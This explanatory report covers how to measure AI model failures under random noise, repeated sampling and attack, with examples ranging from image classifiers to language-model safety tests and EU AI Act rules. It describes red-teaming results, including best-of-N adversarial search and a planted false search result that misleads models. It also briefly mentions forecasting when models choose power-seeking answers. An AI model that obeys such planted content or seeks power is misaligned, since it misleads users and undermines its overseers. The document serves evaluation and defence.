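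Scores had to fall, since 16 answers offer more chances of a mistake than one, but the size of the fall depends on how the mistakes are spread across prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because most of its errors fell on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Repeating a prompt therefore barely lowered its score, and the drop came from having to answer four different prompts. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts they got wrong six times out of six, and half from prompts they got wrong only sometimes.

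A wrong answer to one prompt was only weak evidence that the model would fail on close variants. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In a family about spatial reasoning, a single variant accounted for 78 of the 89 errors, and 15 of the 18 models got it wrong at least once. These errors resemble those of classifier B in the invented example at the start, which had a small pocket of errors close to an input it got right.

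These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one error in a group of mostly older models. Errors in reading pictures also made up 73% of the wrong answers. On families without pictures, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for all 16 answers.

A language model can be consistently wrong. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models' scores on a set of exam questions varied by at most 1.6 points between runs, but a model could still misread the same question every time.

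### From a failure rate to expected incidents

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested safety by sampling repeated answers to the same harmful requests. The study used 90 requests from an existing benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. It compared a conventional test, which collected three answers per request, with a deeper test, which collected 100. Both used a temperature of 0. Another language model graded the answers. In the deeper test, any answer that was harmful, incoherent or not a clear refusal counted as a failure.

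| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 3 answers per request | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 answers per request | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Failure rate, counting only harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |

The next step is a multiplication:

expected failures = number of requests × failure rate

For 100,000 requests, this comes to about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that two models with nearly equal scores on a conventional test can pose very different risks in use.

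The extra answers cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two tests. Three answers per request give a less precise estimate of the average failure rate than 100 do, but not a systematically lower one. At a failure rate of 19.5%, about 53 of Gemma's 270 answers in the short test should have failed. Its score of 0.978 means that at most about 12 did, if each failure lost at least half a mark. The two tests must therefore have scored many answers differently. More answers per request do make the estimate more precise and reveal which requests fail only occasionally.

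The definition of failure also changes the comparison. Gemma's failure rate is 4.2 times that of GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, 11.4 times if unclear refusals count too, and 2.5 times once incoherent answers are included.

The forecast applies only to requests like those in the test. If these make up one in 1,000 of a company's requests, there will be 100 of them in 100,000, and the expected number of failures falls to about 20 for Gemma and 8 for GPT-OSS. If failures come in clusters, the expected number stays the same, but the chance of a day with no failures or very many changes.

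Temperature was a poor equivalent of noise strength. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three of the four models Broadwater tested, and it lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%.

### How failures grow with attempts

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63%. The formula is for a single prompt, and applying it to the average failure rate of many prompts can be badly misleading. The table compares three invented sets of prompts, each with an average failure rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt fails 1% of the time. In the second, the rates vary widely but smoothly, and most are close to zero. In the third, one prompt in 50 fails half the time and the rest never fail.

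| Attempts at each prompt | Same rate for all | Smoothly varying rates | One bad prompt in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 2.0% |

The figures are the share of prompts that have failed at least once. Variation in how easily prompts fail always slows the growth of this share, because the weak prompts fail early and further attempts at them don't increase it.

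The smooth case uses a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves for probabilities, with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, prove that under this assumption the share of prompts that have not failed after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). With α = 0.5, halving that share requires quadrupling the number of attempts. If every prompt instead has the same 1% failure rate, 69 more attempts halve the share, however many came before.

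A comparison based on one attempt can therefore be misleading about which model is more likely to fail under repeated attempts. Suppose model X fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model Y fails half the time on one prompt in 20 and never on the others. Y has the higher failure rate on a single attempt, at 2.5%. But after 100 attempts at each prompt, X has failed at least once on 63% of the prompts and Y on only 5%. Feng and colleagues found similar reversals with repeated attempts in tests of deliberate misuse.

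The calculation is different when each attempt uses a new prompt, as with a stream of unrelated users. If the prompts are independent random draws from the same source, the chance of at least one failure depends only on the average failure rate, and for 100 attempts it is 63% for all three sets in the table. The difficulty is estimating that average, which may depend on a few bad prompts that a small test set doesn't contain.

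### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad those missing prompts are likely to be. Instead of recording whether a model failed on each test prompt, they measure its probability of failing, which can be far below 1%. For n prompts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ and one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

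1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The method extrapolates from the ten highest failure probabilities in the test. It assumes that, for the worst prompts, −ln p falls as a power of the number of prompts, where p is the probability of failure. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a −ln p of 16, or about one failure in nine million tries, and the worst of 1,000 has 8, or one in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves −ln p, so the worst of 10,000 should have 4, or one in 55, and the worst of 100,000 should have 2, or about one in seven. A model that looks safe in a test with 1,000 prompts could then fail regularly on at least one prompt in a larger deployment.

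In tests on dangerous requests, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also tested a setting without attackers, for which they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability, across all of them, that the model would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

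The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts. They also depend heavily on the ten worst test prompts, which vary by chance. Later work focuses on measuring each prompt's probability with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling, which produces rare outputs more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

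Jones and colleagues compare their method with an optimised search for failures, such as an adversarial attack. As with image classifiers, the search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

### One false article in a set of search results

An attack can also change the material a model works with and leave the user's question unchanged. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and asked models 587 questions about them. The models could search the articles and read any number of them. In the adversarial condition, the top result of the first search for each question was a plausible but false article written for that question.

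| Model | Ordinary search | One false article on top | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% |

The true articles were still available, but the models seldom looked for more evidence. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page views per question in the adversarial condition, compared with 6.5 in the ordinary one. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% and 93%, but the group was small and saw only one of the worlds.

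Shah and Ozgur did not tailor the false article to each model's weaknesses, so a more determined attacker might push accuracy below 18.2%. For ordinary use, the missing number is how often a convincing false article comes first. If that happens in a share f of searches and the rest resemble the ordinary condition, GPT-5's accuracy is

65.1% − f × 46.9 points

GPT-5's expected accuracy is 64.6% if the disturbance occurs in one in 100 searches and 60.4% if it occurs in one in ten. The attack measures the damage when the disturbance occurs, but only data on real searches can show how often that happens. Even in the ordinary condition, 43% of the invented websites were designed to have low credibility. GPT-5's 35% error rate in that condition is more relevant to everyday use than its 82% error rate under attack.

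### Whether the two kinds of test rank models alike

PRBench measured the accuracy of 229 image classifiers both under attack and in random noise. No published study appears to do the same for language models, so nobody knows whether the models that best resist attacks also best handle typos, rewording and repeated use.

Existing comparisons address only parts of the question. In the Synthetic Web study, the four models in the table rank in the same order in both conditions, but the ordinary condition tests general question answering, not response to small variations. When the models are ranked by the share of their ordinary accuracy that they keep in the adversarial condition, o3 moves ahead of GPT-5.

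Other studies compare models' results on unaltered text with their results on text that varies in ordinary ways. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing the vocabulary of questions in MMLU, a widely used test, left the ranking almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). The two findings are compatible because any swap counts as an altered ranking, but if two neighbours in a list of 20 models change places, the correlation falls only to 0.99. On two other tests, changes to sentence structure reduced the correlation to 0.87, so rankings are less stable on some tasks than on others.

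*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separately measuring consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to recognise likely failures and the severity of failures, because a more capable model is not automatically more reliable. It is safest to treat attack resistance and ordinary reliability as separate properties too, until someone measures both on the same models.

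### Errors in grading

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't. A language model's answer usually needs a grader, which is often another language model, and the grader's mistakes become part of the result:

measured failure rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. Suppose the true rate is 1%. A grader that catches 90% of failures but also marks 5% of good answers as failures gives a reported rate of 5.9%, and most of the failures it reports are false alarms. A grader that never marks a good answer as a failure but misses half of the real failures gives a reported rate of 0.5%, so the model appears to fail half as often as it does.

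Repeated attempts make a grader's false alarms more serious. If a model never fails but the grader wrongly flags 1% of the model's answers, the chance of at least one apparent failure in 100 attempts is 63%, the same as if the model really failed 1% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic graders against human judgement in tests of attacks. Of 6,642 answers that one grader had marked as harmful, people judged only 1,437 to be harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, 22% and 78%.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders did little better than guessing. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Reported attack success rates can therefore be much too high.

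The study cannot estimate how many harmful answers the first grader missed, because people labelled only the answers it had flagged. Such misses would make a model look more resistant to attack than it is, much as gradient masking does for an image classifier. The labelled sample also left out the many plain refusals that are easy to grade, so the graders are probably more accurate on a full set of answers than on this one.

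Grading errors should matter less for questions with short, definite answers. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong in their test, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. They did not review the answers marked right in the same way. The grading rule has a large effect in Broadwater's study, which counted a reply to a harmful request as a failure if it lacked an explicit refusal, even when it gave no direct help. Such replies made up 14% of Gemma's answers.

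### Carry-over between model versions

Companies replace language models every few months, so an assessor often has results for an earlier version of the model in use. *Humanity's First Exam* includes results for several pairs of earlier and later versions. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, accuracy on a single answer rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the score for all 16 answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%, partly because 5.2 refused fewer harmless questions.

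Whether a newer model scores higher or lower than an older one can depend on the settings. With the most reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% for all 16 answers, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With little reasoning, the newer model scored 74.3% and the older one 80.9%. The uncertainty ranges of the last two figures overlap, so the newer model may not be worse with little reasoning, but it clearly does not keep its nine-point advantage.

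These results all come from ordinary questions. Resistance to attack could change more or less than ordinary performance between versions, and developers often train a new version against the attacks that worked on the last one, so an old attack report is weak evidence about a new model, even one with almost the same name. Sometimes the model name in a request doesn't identify the model that handles it. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

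## How to weigh an attack result before deployment

It is better to list the kinds of noise the model will be exposed to in use, and measure its accuracy under them, before considering what the attack result adds. An assessor who starts with the attack report is likely to test whatever the attackers tested.

### Describing the noise

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim of robustness has to specify what should stay stable and under which changes. What should stay stable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A video filter for children should block some harmless clips rather than let a harmful one through, and the owner of a shoplifter detector may accept false alarms if the detector catches most thieves. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so before testing, the assessor should decide which wrong answers count as failures.

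For a camera, the description of the changes should cover the strength of the noise, how often each strength occurs, whether pixels vary together, and any processing between the sensor and the model. This includes compression, which removed most of the benefit of noise training on ImageNet. To roughly measure the noise strength σ, the assessor can take two photographs of the same still scene, subtract one from the other, and divide the standard deviation of the result by √2. The subtraction also removes any fixed pattern, such as a smudge on the lens, so fixed patterns need a separate test. Finally, the description should give the number of inputs per day and the largest number of failures the operator can accept.

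Some disturbances, such as a covered lens, are too severe for any model to handle. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, treats these as a separate risk from lack of robustness and asks developers to specify the boundary between the two. The model should give the right answer for disturbances below that boundary, and the system should detect more severe ones and intercept the resulting errors.

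An assessor can also record whether attacks are relevant to the system's use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a safety argument for a track detector that separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to natural variation, such as sensor noise. The developers may argue that attacks are not relevant to the detector's use, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve that argument. The detector still has to be robust enough for the difficult conditions specified for its operation.

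### Direct sampling and the rule of three

The simplest way to measure a network's failure rate under noise is to add one random draw of noise to each image in a large labelled set and count the failures. If n independent draws produce no failures, the true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The value 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

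The table applies it to a service that handles 10 million inputs a day.

| Draws without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 10,000 draws with no failures, the true number of failures could still be anywhere from zero to 3,000 a day. The bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n if one draw fails, and to 6.3/n if two fail. The assessor should choose n in advance, because sampling until the figure looks good enough gives a bound that is too low.

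The rule also requires independent draws. A test with 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images has 10,000 draws but covers only 100 images. Suppose one image in 200 is highly vulnerable to noise. There is a 61% chance that the 100 images include no vulnerable ones, in which case adding more noisy copies would not reveal the problem. A test with one noisy copy of each of 10,000 different images would include about 50 vulnerable images.

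### Multi-level splitting for rarer failures

When the acceptable failure rate is too low for direct sampling, the multi-level splitting method of Webb and colleagues can often estimate it. The method needs a score for how close each noisy image is to causing an error. For a classifier, they use the margin between the highest wrong score and the correct one, which rises to zero when the answer becomes wrong. For one image, the procedure is:

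1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies from the noise distribution and compute the score of each.
2. Find the score that the top tenth of the copies reach. This becomes the current level. Discard the copies below it.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the current level, and accept the others with probabilities that keep the copies distributed as the noise would be above that level.
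5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the copies cause errors. Then count the exact share that do.
6. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

For example, if a tenth of the copies survive each of the first five rounds and 32% cause errors in the sixth, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.32, or 3.2 in a million. Without step 4, the duplicates would remain identical, and the later rounds would keep testing the same few points.

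If the noise cannot produce an error on the image, the score never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report the probability as zero. One experiment used a threshold of e⁻²⁵⁰, which is less than one in 10¹⁰⁸.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had already settled 500 questions about this network, finding that a violation was possible in 172 cases and impossible in 328. Splitting gave the right answer in all 500. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per question, compared with three seconds for splitting.

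The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters. Its estimates agreed with direct sampling where errors were common enough for both methods to measure, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour.

Splitting doesn't always need fewer network runs than direct sampling. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps, each round of moves runs the network 10 million times. Splitting would need 50 million runs for the example above, but the same number of direct draws would produce about 160 failures, enough for a good estimate. At a failure rate of one in a trillion, splitting would need roughly 110 million runs, while direct sampling would need a trillion draws to produce one failure on average.

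The estimate is only as accurate as the noise model, because the method never samples noise that the model excludes. The method also assumes that its random steps spread the copies over the whole region above each level. This takes more steps in higher dimensions, and CIFAR-10 needed more than MNIST. The method could miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by low scores, because the early rounds might discard every copy near it. An assessor can repeat the run with twice as many steps to see whether the estimate changes, and can compare the estimate with direct sampling at a noise level where failures are common.

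In these image experiments, each run covered the noise around one image. Splitting can show that noise causes an error on a given photograph once in a billion times, but not how many other photographs have much higher error rates. The rule of three still applies to the number of images. Webb and colleagues also accept that their method may not suit a system with a capable adversary, who needs only one error, however rare.

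### What the attack result adds

Once the assessor has measured accuracy under the expected noise, the value of the attack result depends on the strength of the evidence that the model resists attacks and on where its inputs come from. In the table, a "broken" model is one that a standard attack defeats on nearly every image, and "selected" inputs are those picked by a search, as in best-of-N sampling.

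| Attack evidence | Noise within the radius | Larger random noise | Structured corruptions | Selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified result | **Accept** for the certified images, because the proof rules out errors there. | **Measure**, because the proof ends at the radius. | **Measure**, because fog or blur usually moves an image past the radius. | **Accept** only if every candidate lies within the radius of a certified input. |
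| Resists adaptive attacks | **Expect few errors** and confirm with a short noise test, since a better attack may still find some. | **Good sign, but measure**. Resistant networks often gain in strong noise and lose in light noise. | **Measure**. Resistant networks often do worse in fog and low contrast. | **Some reassurance**, if the attack searched the same inputs at least as hard as the system will. |
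| Resists PGD alone | **Measure**, because PGD may have missed nearby errors. | **Measure**, because the resistance may be false. | **Measure**, because even real resistance predicts little here. | **Do not rely on it**. Selection may find the errors that PGD missed. |
| Broken model | **Measure**. Errors exist but may be too rare to matter. | **Measure**. Eight such networks had between 45% and 87% accuracy in the same noise. | **Measure**. Some of the best models on corruptions have almost no attack resistance. | **Reject, or limit the search**. Selection can turn a rare error into the usual output. |

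An assessor who expects a structured corruption such as fog has to test the model on it, whether the model comes with a robustness proof or fails every attack.

Webb and colleagues found a case that supports the cautious verdict for a certified model in larger noise. They measured an MNIST network's failure rate while it trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Errors also became rarer under random changes of up to 0.2. But under changes of up to 0.3, they became more common again after about 20 passes through the training data, which someone who checked only the certified radius would have missed.

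### An invented case: batteries on a conveyor belt

A recycling company wants to use a camera classifier to spot lithium batteries, which can start fires, in the waste on a conveyor belt. The company, the classifier and all the figures are invented. The images are 128 by 128 pixels in colour, so each contains 49,152 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The cameras take 2 million images a day, and the sensor noise has a σ of 0.05. The company has already planned for the classifier's mistakes on clean images and will accept at most 100 more a day from noise.

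The developer's report describes a PGD attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack found an error for every image, at a median L2 distance of 0.25. The sensor noise has a typical length of 11.1, about 44 times that distance. This case therefore fits the table's entry for a broken model facing random noise larger than the attack, where the recommendation is to measure the model's performance under that noise.

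The assessor can still use the distances to make a rough estimate of the failure rate. The flat-boundary formula predicts about one failure every two days if the assessor uses only the median distance. But the full list of distances shows that 1% of the images are only 0.10 from an error. For these images, the formula predicts a failure rate of 2.3%, or 455 failures a day. Since attack distances are upper bounds, the assessor treats 455 as a minimum and already suspects that the classifier will exceed the limit.

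The assessor then takes 20,000 different images that the classifier gets right without noise and adds one draw of noise to each. The classifier gets 14 of the noisy images wrong. At 2 million images a day, that rate means 1,400 failures a day, with a 95% range of about 770 to 2,350. The company can't use the classifier under its present lighting.

Brighter lamps would halve σ to 0.025. At that level, the formula predicts less than one failure a day, but the company still needs to measure the failure rate. The limit of 100 in 2 million is one in 20,000, so by the rule of three the test needs 60,000 new images without a failure. The assessor runs the test and finds no failures.

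| | Present lamps, σ = 0.05 | Brighter lamps, σ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from attack distances | at least 455 a day | less than 1 a day |
| Failures in the noise test | 14 in 20,000 | 0 in 60,000 |
| 95% range for failures per day | 770 to 2,350 | 0 to 100 |

The company should deploy the classifier with the brighter lamps. If the test had produced one failure, the upper bound would have been 158 a day, and the company would have had to reject the classifier or plan a larger test.

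A stronger attack that halved every distance would not change this verdict, because the failure rate comes from the noise test, not the distances. The verdict depends much more on the lamps. If they dimmed enough to raise σ from 0.025 to 0.035, failures would rise, by the formula, from less than one a day to at least 43. The company should photograph a still test card at the start of each shift to measure σ, and stop relying on the classifier if σ exceeds the tested level.

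The test also added independent noise to each pixel. If noise recorded from the real cameras has stripes or other patterns, the assessor should repeat the test with that noise, since patterned noise can push an image much further towards a boundary. New battery designs would require a new test, because the 60,000 images would no longer represent what is on the belt.

If the company began charging customers extra for batteries, some would have a reason to disguise them. The classifier's vulnerability to attack would then be a problem in itself, and random noise testing, however extensive, would not address it. The assessor would need to test disguises customers could actually use, such as tape or paint, instead of changes to individual pixels.

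### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in healthcare, employment and law enforcement. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers failures from noise and failures from attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Sensor noise most naturally falls under this paragraph, although the article doesn't mention it.

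Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data. Developers must include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", so they could argue that such examples aren't relevant to a particular use. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists the two paragraphs as separate duties. Developers therefore can't rely on evidence of attack resistance alone to satisfy paragraph 4, or on a good noise test to satisfy paragraph 5.

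The assessment catalogue mentioned earlier instead puts sensor noise and adversarial examples in the same risk area, because adversarial examples generally reflect weaknesses in a model that also matter when nobody is attacking it. This grouping is a reasonable guide to finding weaknesses, but the two still need separate tests.

As of late 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules without changing the article's text. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

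The same regulation moves machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. If the battery detector were a safety component of a sorting machine, its requirements would come mainly from machinery law. The Commission has to add rules to machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and those rules should apply by 2 August 2028.

Another amendment concerns products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's relevant conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This doesn't apply to the accuracy or robustness requirements, so the developer still needs evidence about errors in ordinary use.

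Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold, radius or noise level. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a system that conforms to an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirement that standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

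The draft standards, like the Act, treat robustness and resistance to adversarial examples separately. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, describes prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. A cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates that draft to June 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists a third draft, on evaluating computer vision systems.

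Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international robustness standard, a broad overview of ways to assess neural networks. They propose adding standards for particular fields that would identify which disturbances matter there and how best to test for them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests some general methods for Article 15, namely stress tests, checks for changes in the incoming data, and deliberately introduced faults.

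For now, developers have to choose a threshold and justify it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a compliance checklist that includes a question about what number corresponds to their "appropriate" level of robustness. For the invented battery detector, the answer would be one noise-induced failure in 20,000 images at σ = 0.025, with 95% confidence.
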